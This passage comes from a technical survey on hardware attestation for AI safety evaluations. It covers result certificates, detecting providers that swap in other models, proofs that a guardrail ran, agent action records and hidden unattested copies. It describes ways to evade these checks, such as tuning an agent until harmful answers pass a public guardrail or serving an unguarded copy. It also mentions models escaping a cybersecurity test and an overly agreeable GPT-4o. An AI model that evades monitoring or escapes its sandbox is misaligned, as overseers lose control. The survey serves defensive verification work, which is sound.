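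*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different solution called TLSLatch, which leaves the TLS software unchanged. A gate on the client's side lets the opening message through, then holds back everything that follows until the server proves that its half of the key exchange, *g*^*y*, comes from inside the protected machine. If the proof fails, the gate discards the waiting data.

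Neither fix stops an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine that produces a valid attestation for its own session. To prevent this, the client has to check which server it has reached, using a key certificate for the operator and a list of approved chips.

#### Secrets at greater risk than signed results

A redirected connection does harm as soon as the data reaches the attacker, because nobody can take back the weights or the questions. The victim may never find out, since every check succeeded. A finished result certificate is much less exposed because its signature covers the record itself, so it doesn't matter who delivers it. An attacker who relays a certificate can withhold it, but any change to the score will invalidate the signature.

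The attacker could also interfere before the test by reading the weights, altering them and sending the altered version to the genuine enclave. The enclave would then certify the wrong model, but the model hash in the certificate would reveal the swap. The main exception is a system that signs results with an attested key, as CACTEE does, because an attacker who can extract the enclave's TLS key may also be able to extract the signing key and forge results.

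In the seven steps above, the parties encrypt *K*_D and *K*_A directly to the key in the report, which stops an attacker who can only forward messages. It doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen *sk*_E, who could also decrypt messages recorded earlier. An enclave should therefore create a new key pair for each test and delete *sk*_E as soon as it has recovered *K*_D and *K*_A. Double Blind Evals ties its connections to a key in the report, so it also depends on that key staying secret, although the published advisories are about other products.

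Stolen questions can also undermine later certificates. If a developer obtains a private test in this way and trains on it, the next certificate will have a valid signature, the right hashes and an accurate count, but its score will be misleading and nothing in the certificate will show it.

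## Linking the certificate to the model that users reach

A result certificate identifies a model by its hash, but a user sees only a product name in an app or an API. The provider decides which files and settings that name refers to, and can change them without changing the name. The certificate is therefore of little use unless the user can tell that the answers come from the model with that hash.

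*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts of a hosted AI system that can change without notice. The table shows which of these changes would alter a hash of the weights.

| Part | Example of a change | New hash? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | Yes |
| Precision | The provider quantizes the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory | Yes |
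| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | The provider deletes an instruction to refuse certain requests | No |
| Filters | The provider lets more doubtful answers through | No |
| Sampling settings | The provider makes the answers more random | No |
| Routing | A busy service sends some requests to a smaller model | No, but those answers come from a model with a different hash |

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the problem to a training update and withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

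### A name without a fixed meaning

Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable if it leads to the same system in every situation where people rely on it. In their notation, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that a user reaches through the name *i* in situation *c*, such as a particular date, country or type of account. The name is stable over a set of situations *C* if

*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*,

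where *s* is one fixed configuration. A safety claim about an unstable name may be true of the system that the assessor tested, but nobody can later find out which system that was.

They describe three threats to stability:

- The provider updates the system as part of normal maintenance.
- The provider serves different configurations to different users or regions, or another company hosts an altered copy under the same name.
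- The provider changes the system and tunes the new version to answer known test questions as the old one did, so that nobody notices.

Only the last involves deception. A certificate can lose its connection to the product even if everyone is honest.

As a partial solution, OpenAI's API used to return a value called system_fingerprint, which was supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values for six model names between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and settings each time. Each name produced between 37 and 223 different values, and the most common value never accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers. Four of the names included a date and were meant to refer to a fixed version, but their values varied too.

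The field therefore can't serve as a reference for safety claims. A new value does not show that the weights changed, because it can also reflect different hardware or serving software, and OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers. OpenAI has since deprecated the field.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two remedies. The provider can run the model in a TEE that signs its answers, which would reveal all three kinds of change but requires the provider's cooperation. Alternatively, outsiders can send the model test questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. This requires no permission, but a provider that recognises the questions can defeat the test.

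### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of the first remedy, which produced the toxicity figures in the opening case. Their design has six goals:

- Model verifiability: the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- Audit verifiability: the attestation ties the result to an approved version of the audit.
- Confidentiality: the weights and the audit data stay secret.
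- Transparency: the hashes are public, and outsiders can repeat the build of the enclave's software.
- Statelessness: no trace of one user's session remains for the next.
- Output verifiability: users can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The last goal connects the certificate to the user. The design pursues the six goals through three protocols, PREPARE, ATTESTABLEAUDIT and INFERENCE. Each starts with a fresh enclave and uses attested key release, so the other parties check the enclave before sending it any secrets.

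PREPARE compresses a model that is too large for the audit machine. The developer sends the original model, *M*, to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave decrypts it, makes a quantized version, *M*_q, and hashes both. It then publishes an attestation of the two hashes in a transparency log, returns *M*_q encrypted to the developer, and shuts down. Anyone can now confirm that *M*_q came from *M*.

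In ATTESTABLEAUDIT, the developer sends *M*_q to the enclave, and the assessor sends the audit code and data. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in the model or the audit from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The audit code returns one overall result, *R*, which the enclave publishes in the log with an attestation before shutting down.

Schnabl and colleagues state that this attestation binds the result to the model and the audit. But in their pseudocode, the enclave passes only the hashes of the model and the audit to the hardware for signing, and publishes *R* separately. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would let someone replace *R* without invalidating the signature. Including *R* in the attested data, as in the result certificates described earlier, would fix this.

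INFERENCE then serves the model to a user.

1. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in the attestation of its own public key.
2. The developer checks this attestation and sends the encrypted model. The enclave hashes the model and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the log.
3. The user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt, *p*.
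4. The enclave runs the model in a sandbox and obtains an answer, *x*.
5. The enclave requests a final attestation that covers H(*M*), *p*, *x* and *R*. It encrypts this together with the answer and sends both to the user.
6. The enclave shuts down.

The final attestation amounts to a signed statement that the model with this hash, which scored *R* in the audit, gave answer *x* to prompt *p*. A user who receives dangerous instructions from a model with a good score can show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something, and the developer cannot dismiss it as a forged screenshot.

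#### What the final attestation leaves to the user

The hash in the final attestation covers only the model. A provider could keep the audited weights and change the system prompt in the enclave's software. This would change the enclave's measurement, but users would notice only if they compared it with a reference value for software that contains the approved prompt. If the provider supplied the prompt in an unmeasured file, the measurement would stay the same. The serving enclave should therefore start only if its system prompt and sampling settings match those in the result certificate. Filters need similar treatment, especially if they run on another machine.

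Routing is easier to control because each answer has its own attestation. If the provider sends a request to a cheaper model outside the enclave, the answer arrives without a valid attestation. This protects users only if their app compares the hashes and rejects such answers, since few people will compare hashes by hand. If the provider wrote the app, someone independent has to check that it does this.

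Attestation can also be too strict. Any change to the configuration produces a different report, which Ristea and Mavroudis count as an advantage. But a provider that fixes a security hole in its serving software also changes the measurement, and repeating the whole safety test after every such fix would be wasteful. An assessor could require an exact match for the weights, system prompt and sampling settings, and keep a list of acceptable versions for the rest of the software. Someone would still have to judge whether a new version can affect the model's answers.

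Statelessness causes delays. In the published pseudocode, the enclave shuts down after a single answer. Copying the compressed Llama into a new enclave takes up to two minutes, and a very large model would take much longer to copy and hash. A commercial service would probably keep the weights loaded and erase only the conversation, so users would depend on the software to erase it correctly.

### What the prototype cost

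Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They tested it on general knowledge, summarising news articles, and toxicity, with 500 prompts for each test. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
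|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. At 1.84 tokens per second, an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 English words, takes more than three and a half minutes, compared with two seconds at the GPU's rate.

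The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor outside an enclave ($2.61 / $0.12). Based on the same table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12).

The protection itself accounts for very little of this gap. With the same number of cores, the enclave was about 10% slower than the unprotected machine. It cost more than twice as much mainly because Nitro Enclaves required renting a larger machine, part of which served the host. The rest of the gap comes from running a language model without a GPU.

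Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on protected GPUs to have an overhead as small as fivefold. Measurements on such GPUs suggest that even this estimate was too high. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on an H100 with and without a TEE. With one request at a time, the TEE reduced the speed from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, it reduced the speed from 971 to 943, a loss of less than 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. These figures don't include a signed attestation for every answer or any extra charge for renting a confidential machine, but they are consistent with the small overheads in the other H100 tests described earlier. For models that fit on one protected GPU, computing overhead is no longer a strong reason to leave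 users without attestation.

### Does an audit of the compressed model count?

PREPARE lets a developer audit a small version of a model, *M*_q, and serve the large one, *M*. Schnabl and colleagues argue that the attested link between the two can convince others that the audit of *M*_q is a valid approximation for *M*. Like PAL\*M's certificates of compression, the link proves only that *M*_q was derived from *M*, so the developer still needs separate evidence that an audit of *M* would give similar results.

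Their toxicity results were similar with and without compression, but the test was too small to rule out a real difference. Out of 500 answers each, the 2-bit version of Llama gave 10 toxic ones, the 4-bit version 12 and the 8-bit version 11. The uncompressed model, in the separate GPU run, gave 13. With 12 toxic answers in 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 4.2%, so compression could have changed it considerably without the test showing it.

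Compression had a clearer effect on ability. The 4-bit model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. Other settings, such as how much text the model could take in at once, and wrongly formatted answers may explain some of the difference. When the researchers counted only properly formatted answers, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions scored similarly, at 56.2% and 57.5%.

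A loss of ability from compression matters most in tests for dangerous skills. If an assessor tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the compressed version may fail at steps that the full version can manage, and the audit would then make the full model look safer than it is. Compression could also weaken a model's refusals, which would make the full model look less safe than it is.

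The final attestation can hide this problem. If a developer serves the full model after auditing the compressed one, the user receives a statement that contains the hash of *M* but the score of *M*_q. The statement should name both versions and say which one the assessor tested. Testing the version that users will reach would be better still. The prototype compressed Llama because it used Nitro Enclaves, whereas an H100 can hold the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that models too large for a single GPU will still need a preparation step, though newer hardware that protects several GPUs together may remove that need.

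### Testing a service from the outside

Without attestation, outsiders have only a model's answers to judge which model they are using. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers and tested three in depth. Of 24 endpoints (addresses that each claimed to serve a particular model), 11 failed a test of the model's identity and another three deviated substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

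Safety results also differed, with some resold models scoring lower for harmfulness than the official ones and others scoring nearly twice as high. Users of the resold models could have learned very little about them from a certificate for the official model. Zhang and colleagues caution that such tests support a suspicion of substitution but don't prove it, and that their measurements are not evidence about the other 14 services.

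#### What simple tests miss

Cai and colleagues examined whether existing tests could detect a provider secretly serving a different model. They focused particularly on quantized versions, which save money and behave much like the original.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | 49–52% correct at telling quantized from original models, where guessing gives 50% |
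| Ask the model what it is | Models named their family but rarely their size or precision, and a system prompt could make them claim to be another model |
| Compare many answers statistically with those of the original | Weak for smaller models; for larger ones, no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the quantized version |
| Compare scores on a public test | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on general knowledge, and its quantized version 77.8% |
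| Compare the probabilities the model assigned to each token | The most sensitive test, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities and the tester needs a copy of the model |

Comparing answers for an exact match also failed, because commercial services' answers never matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, even with randomness switched off. Slight differences in hardware and software caused the mismatches. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

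Where an API returns token probabilities, they are a strong signal for detecting changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities of a single output token to detect changes as small as one step of further training. Their method tracks a service over time, so it can detect that something changed after an audit. But a provider can block the method by no longer returning probabilities.

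#### Newer tests and honest changes

Later researchers have concentrated on a different weakness, which is that an honest provider's settings can make it look as if the provider has substituted another model. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that many tests compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so they can wrongly flag a provider that has only changed its system prompt.

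*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two kinds of change. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the service. For an answer with tokens *t*, the score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is how surprising the actual token was, *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A change of settings tends to shift the scores of all answers together. The test removes such a shift by adjusting the assumed randomness, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would normally produce, it flags the service.

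The researchers tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Across 26 services they classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated a provider that answered 10% of requests with a substitute. With 200 requests, the test caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older statistical tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, caught it 0% of the time.

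The test's most relevant failure for safety certificates came when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B was substituted from the developer's own platform with default settings, the test caught none of the cases at 10% substitution and only 7% at 25%. A certificate has to distinguish versions this similar, because an update can change a model's safety without changing its general style. The method also requires a copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models.

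*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that also works for closed models. The tester asks a model five questions, 50 times each, that require it to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models have characteristic preferences, so the pattern of answers serves as a fingerprint, which the tester compares with a stored fingerprint from a trusted source. Among 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test clearly separated honest services from those that had replaced the model completely. An audit cost at most five cents for each of the four models whose costs the researchers calculated.

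The fingerprint was also sensitive to settings. The researchers kept the same models but made changes such as adding a system prompt or requesting a particular answer format. With moderate changes, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash 99–100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable, but even minor changes caused false alarms in up to 31% of audits.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at which tools a model selects, such as a search engine or a calculator. It detected every substitution in 630 pairs of models, but wrongly flagged 7% of honest services that had added a system prompt.

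Whether an alarm is false depends on the purpose of the test. A new system prompt may not matter to a customer checking that they got the model they paid for, but it may invalidate the audit result behind a safety certificate. Tests designed to ignore such changes are therefore less useful for certification. More sensitive tests can detect them but cannot show whether the provider changed the weights, the prompt or something harmless.

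#### Combining fingerprints with a certificate

Miao and colleagues mostly took their reference fingerprints from the developers' official APIs. That works for checking resellers, but a relying party may also distrust the developer. An enclave could provide a better reference by running the fingerprint questions on the model during the safety test and including the answers in the result certificate. Outsiders could then compare any later service with the model that the assessor tested. Collecting 5,000 reference answers cost less than a dollar for each model whose costs the researchers calculated.

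Publishing the fingerprint questions would help a dishonest provider recognise them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using a public set that anyone can check and a private set that changes over time. If a provider tunes its system to the public questions, the private ones may still reveal the change. They also recommend sending the questions from varied accounts and locations so that they look like ordinary traffic. The unsolved problems that Miao and colleagues list include providers selectively recognising test questions.

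Fingerprints are most useful for catching unannounced updates by providers that aren't trying to hide them. A changed fingerprint could prompt a new audit or justify demanding an explanation. The final attestation in Schnabl and colleagues' design confirms that a particular answer came from a certified model, which fingerprints cannot do.

### Which services attest their models today

*Beyond Training*, which reviewed the public documentation of four large vendors in September 2026, found none that offers attested inference through its main API.

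| Vendor | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Rents out Nitro Enclaves, but its Bedrock AI service does not run models in a TEE that customers can check |
| Google | Rents out confidential virtual machines and an attestation service, but Vertex AI does not offer attested execution of Gemini or partner models |
| Anthropic | Documents no confidential inference |
| OpenAI | Documents no confidential inference |

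These companies may use TEEs internally, but users who receive no attestation cannot use them as evidence. According to the survey, attested inference should be feasible within two to three years, and the delay comes from product decisions, since the technology already exists.

Anthropic signs its model's intermediate reasoning so that its API can later recognise the text as Claude's, and Google does something similar for Gemini. These signatures protect a conversation against tampering, but they come from the provider's own systems and do not let an outsider check which weights were running. A provider could switch to a new model and still produce valid signatures.

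Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp attests its hardware and software to the user's phone. Its purpose is to keep messages private, so the phone does not check whether the model has passed a safety test. Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's comparable service, Private Cloud Compute, as an example of a system whose software outsiders can rebuild and inspect. Smaller companies such as Phala also sell AI services that run in TEEs.

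Trask and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, which shows that Google can run one of its commercial models that way. But the test was set up for assessors in a single project, and the survey found no equivalent for Google's API customers. It also found no frontier model from any of the four vendors that customers could reach through an attested API. Even with a perfect result certificate, users of these models would have to trust the provider's claim that the certified model is the one they are using.

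## Proving that a safety filter ran on a live answer

A result certificate describes how a model behaved in a past test. Many services also depend on a guardrail, a safety checker that screens the inputs, answers or actions of a system in use. A provider can switch off its guardrail after a successful test, and the model's hash will stay the same. Users who rely on the guardrail therefore need evidence that it ran for the particular answer they received.

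Proof that a safety filter ran matters most to users of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks. AI coding tools now let many more people build an agent and offer it as a bot on a messaging platform. The developer may claim that a well-known guardrail checks every answer, but users can't inspect the bot, and the developer usually wants to keep its instructions secret.

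### A public guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that measures a public guardrail but keeps the agent private.

1. The developer starts an enclave with a public wrapper program, *f*, which contains the guardrail and its settings. The hardware measures *f*.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
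3. A user sends a message, *x*. The agent works out an answer, *r*, while the guardrail checks its inputs, tool calls and output.
4. The wrapper computes *d* = H(*x*, *r*), puts it into the free field of an attestation report, and returns the report with the answer.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the published wrapper, and recomputes *d*.

If a developer edits the guardrail, the measurement changes, and if they bypass the guardrail, the answer has no valid report. The measurement does not depend on the agent, so the developer can rewrite the agent's instructions without a new assessment. Jin and colleagues count this as an advantage over Attestable Audits, which tie the evidence to a tested model. The drawback is that the report contains no information about how the agent behaves.

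The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. A proxy program inside the enclave is the agent's only configured route to a model, so the proxy can apply the guardrail to everything that passes between them. It holds each answer until the text is complete, so users don't see the words appear one by one.

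In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token and requests an attested reply. This version is weaker than the protocol because its reports cover only the answer, so a report on "Yes, that is safe" would stay valid if somebody presented it as the reply to a different question. The agent also writes its answer twice, once for the program that requests the report and once for the user. In the printed example, the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole", while the visible answer begins "No. You should not put the entire". Jin and colleagues may have edited the conversation for print, but a user who hashed the visible answer would get a mismatch. It would be safer for the wrapper to request the report itself, using the final text.

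### Tampering, speed and price

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials confirm that the software makes its comparisons correctly, but no agent tried to get around the guardrail in any of them.

The speed tests used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, classifies content as safe or unsafe. Loki, an open-source tool, picks out the factual claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence.

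| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks content | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent answers a ToxicChat prompt | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki checks facts | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent answers a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. In total, a screened chat answer takes about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5, and a fact-checked one 23 seconds instead of 18. Users would notice the delay from fact-checking far more than the delay from the enclave. Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough.

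The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary machine ($0.0104 per hour) that can run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needed the larger machine mainly for its memory, because a complete Linux system has to fit inside the enclave. A developer who already rents a machine of that size would probably see a much smaller cost increase.

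### What a valid proof is worth

The guardrail performed much worse than the cryptography. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe content. If that rate holds for an agent's answers, about 46 of every 100 unsafe answers will get through with a valid proof that the guardrail ran.

A user with a valid proof cares more about what share of the answers that pass are unsafe. That share was 13% in the test data, but the published rates imply that nearly a quarter of that data was unsafe before filtering. If only 1 answer in 100 were unsafe before filtering, about 0.5% of those that passed would be unsafe. A valid proof would then mean that the risk was roughly half what it would be without a guardrail. Loki caught 81% of false statements but also rejected 39% of true ones.

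These rates describe ordinary mistakes, but a dishonest developer can make the guardrail fail more often. Users can check the guardrail's measurement only if its code is public, so the developer can study that code in private and adjust the agent until harmful answers pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and still presents a valid proof. A secret guardrail would be harder to defeat, but users would then need an auditor to vouch for its hash, as with the secret judges that Bicakci proposes.

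Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community regards as best practice, based on shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break the guardrails. A guardrail that misses almost half of the unsafe content would be a poor choice by that standard, even if the developer can prove that it ran.

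#### Unmeasured code inside the enclave

Nobody outside has checked the agent, yet it runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If it could run arbitrary commands there, it might disable the guardrail or request a signed report for text that the guardrail never checked. The wrapper's measurement would still be correct because it is taken at launch.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper should accept only written instructions from the developer, not executable code. This removes the most direct danger. But people use OpenClaw because it can run tools, and a written instruction can still tell it to run a command if the wrapper allows that. So the wrapper also has to stop the agent's tools from accessing the guardrail and the program that requests reports. Anyone who reviews the public code should examine this separation first.

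#### Calls to outside services

In the experiments, both models ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent its requests for Llama Guard to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. The report proves that the measured wrapper sent the text there and acted on the verdict that came back, but not that Llama Guard produced the verdict.

The wrapper can check a server's key certificate to confirm that it has reached the genuine service, and Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether they trust that service. But reaching the genuine service does not guarantee that it runs a particular model, as the studies of substituted models showed. Gloria Z explains that the same limit applies to privacy. A user can run OpenClaw in a Nitro Enclave and verify every byte of its software, but Anthropic will still receive the prompts if the agent uses Claude through its API.

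Running the guardrail model inside the enclave would close this gap for the verdict. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype showed that Nitro Enclaves are too slow for this, but a protected GPU would be fast enough.

*Beyond Training* found that all four large vendors it reviewed filter content, but none attaches a hardware-backed certificate to individual outputs. The survey estimates that such certificates are about five to ten years away, compared with two to three years for attested inference. That gap seems too wide, because once a vendor runs its model and filter in a TEE, signing an answer takes one more attestation report, which added about a tenth of a second in Jin and colleagues' prototype.

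### Records of what an agent did

An agent can do harm without writing a harmful answer, for example by deleting files or sending money to the wrong account. An auditor investigating such harm needs a record of the agent's actions. The agent's own software usually writes and signs that record, so altered software could sign a false one.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes binding a record of an agent's action to a hardware report. The record lists the action, the person or rule that authorised it, the tool calls and the outcome. As with a result certificate, the signed report covers a hash of the outcome and a nonce, and one of its measurements identifies the model. An auditor then judges the authorisation and the machine separately. This is most useful when an action was validly authorised but the machine was running the wrong model, because the record alone would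 not reveal the problem.

The paper tried this with a TPM, a security chip that keeps measurements in registers and signs them. The experiment covered four cases.

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different measurement in the model's register | Contested |
| An old report in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome attached to a genuine report | Rejected |

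All four came out as intended, which shows that the protocol's logic works but is weak evidence of its security in practice. The TPM was a software simulation on one workstation, so no hardware protected its keys. The action record was synthetic, a made-up value stood in for the hash of a real model, and a simple script replaced a full verifier. Every action was authorised, so the run did not test the other authorisation verdicts. The paper acknowledges most of these limits and proposes a test on real hardware as the next step.

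Auditors would also need a common format to compare records from different agents. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft internet specification, defines one for messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. The signed records can go into a transparency log or form part of a machine's attestation evidence.

This kind of record contains what the agent's software observed. If a tool reports that it deleted a file, the record includes that report whether or not the file is gone.

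### TRACE

Several large companies are backing a broader format called TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software for AI, introduced TRACE in June 2026. In August, it contributed the format to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi, as OPAQUE's development partners, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter rather than a founding collaborator.

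The documentation for version 0.1 of TRACE (2026) includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record uses the EAT format and links to an entry in a transparency log. The table lists the record's main fields and the questions a reader would still have to settle.

| Field | Content in the sample | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Did the machine that wrote the record hold the weights? |
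| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | What does the measured software do? |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, with the mode "enforce" | Are the rules any good? |
| Data class | "confidential" | Did someone classify the data correctly? |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | What were the calls? |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict, "affirming" | Is the verifier trustworthy? |

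The model field is the most doubtful. The sample names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights, but a company that uses Claude through an API never holds the weights and would have to rely on Anthropic for the hash. The sample's time of issue is also in June 2025, a year before the date in its log entry. These values are only illustrative, but a real verifier would have to catch such a mismatch. The sample has no field for a user's question or the agent's answer, so a record like it could not show that a guardrail had checked a particular reply.

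Neither the Linux Foundation nor OPAQUE cites an independent security test of TRACE. Both mention about 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks, which suggests interest, though automated systems can download the same package many times. Version 0.1 is a developer preview, according to its documentation, and changes could break existing software. The project's governance was also unsettled. The August announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of it.

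In its announcement, OPAQUE (2026) argues that TRACE can prove what agents "actually did", and cites the case in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That case shows why such records would be useful, but also how they could miss something. TRACE's reference software enforces its rules when an agent calls a tool. If an agent escaped without going through a tool call, its actions would not be recorded, and the record would be genuine but incomplete.

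### The copy that nobody attests

An operator can also deliberately leave activity out of the attestation. An attestation report covers one virtual machine, and Gloria Z points out that the host's hypervisor can start a second one with a different model or without any monitoring. The two machines are isolated, so the attested one cannot detect the other. Showing that the attested machines account for all the activity is known as the completeness problem.

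The second, unguarded copy does no harm to a user whose app rejects answers without a valid report. But many guardrails exist to protect other people from the user. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to ask for proof that a guardrail ran, and would prefer the unguarded copy. A regulator would still receive flawless records from the guarded copy.

Agents raise the same difficulty, because an unattested copy can act without leaving any record. Banks, code repositories and other services could refuse requests from agents that do not present attestation evidence. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Intel envisages such checks before an agent gets access to data or tools. The checks would protect only the services that require them.

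An operator can reach a proposed treaty limit by secretly diverting even a small share of a data centre's computing. Gloria Z gives the example of 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Diverting 1% of this capacity gives the operator 10¹⁷ operations per second, which adds up to 10²⁴ operations after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To enforce such a limit, an auditor would have to account for more than 99% of the computing.

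#### Ways to look for hidden work

One proposal is to count the work each chip does and compare the total with the jobs the operator has declared. Chips already have performance counters that could supply the figures, but attackers can use them to infer secrets, so Nvidia's confidential mode disables them. A governance scheme would need counters that auditors can read but the host can't exploit.

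Auditors could also measure a building's power use and network traffic from outside the chips. Training and inference produce different patterns, so secret training might show up. An unguarded copy of a chatbot would be harder to spot because it produces the same pattern as the guarded one, and only the total would be too high. *Beyond Training* classifies per-request energy monitoring as speculative and reports finding no vendor that offers it.

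A memory challenge tests whether a GPU holds the model the operator claims. The auditor asks for a quick calculation that uses the model's weights, and a GPU with something else in its memory cannot reply in time. This could reveal a swapped model, but the same model running without its safety filter would pass.

Recomputation is meant to catch operators who exaggerate the size of declared jobs to hide other jobs. The auditor picks declared jobs at random and repeats them, perhaps inside an enclave to keep the data private. If 1% of the declarations are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false declaration. The sample can't include undeclared jobs, so one design also sends all encrypted traffic through a gateway, where the auditor selects packets and demands the matching declaration. Repeating a job exactly is difficult, even with the random-number settings on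 record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* notes that parallel chips can round differently when they add the same numbers in a different order.

Together, these checks would force a dishonest operator to keep its false accounts consistent across all of them. Gloria Z still lists completeness among the problems that have no settled design. The research protocols she reviewed for TEE-based verification used a small model in a processor's enclave, and nobody has yet shown that they work for frontier models in a production data centre. *Beyond Training* rates none of its twenty mechanisms as adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

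## Side channels and faults caused by software

The certificates described so far assume that an enclave keeps its secrets and calculates correctly, but software on the host can sometimes expose the secrets or cause errors in the calculations. An operator who can attack the attested machine this way does not need to hide a second one. The host still runs the rest of the computer. It controls when the protected virtual machine runs and which physical memory it gets, and it delivers interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop one task and attend to another. The host's own programs and the enclave also share the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data.

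Encryption hides the contents of memory but not how a program uses it. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, SEV-SNP is not designed to stop side-channel attacks. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) reports the same of Intel's TDX. Both vendors have blocked particular attacks but leave much of the problem to software developers.

### How one secret bit escapes

Suppose a grading program in an enclave gives each answer a secret verdict *b*, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and then acts on it:

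if *b* = 1, run the code in page A; otherwise, run the code in page B.

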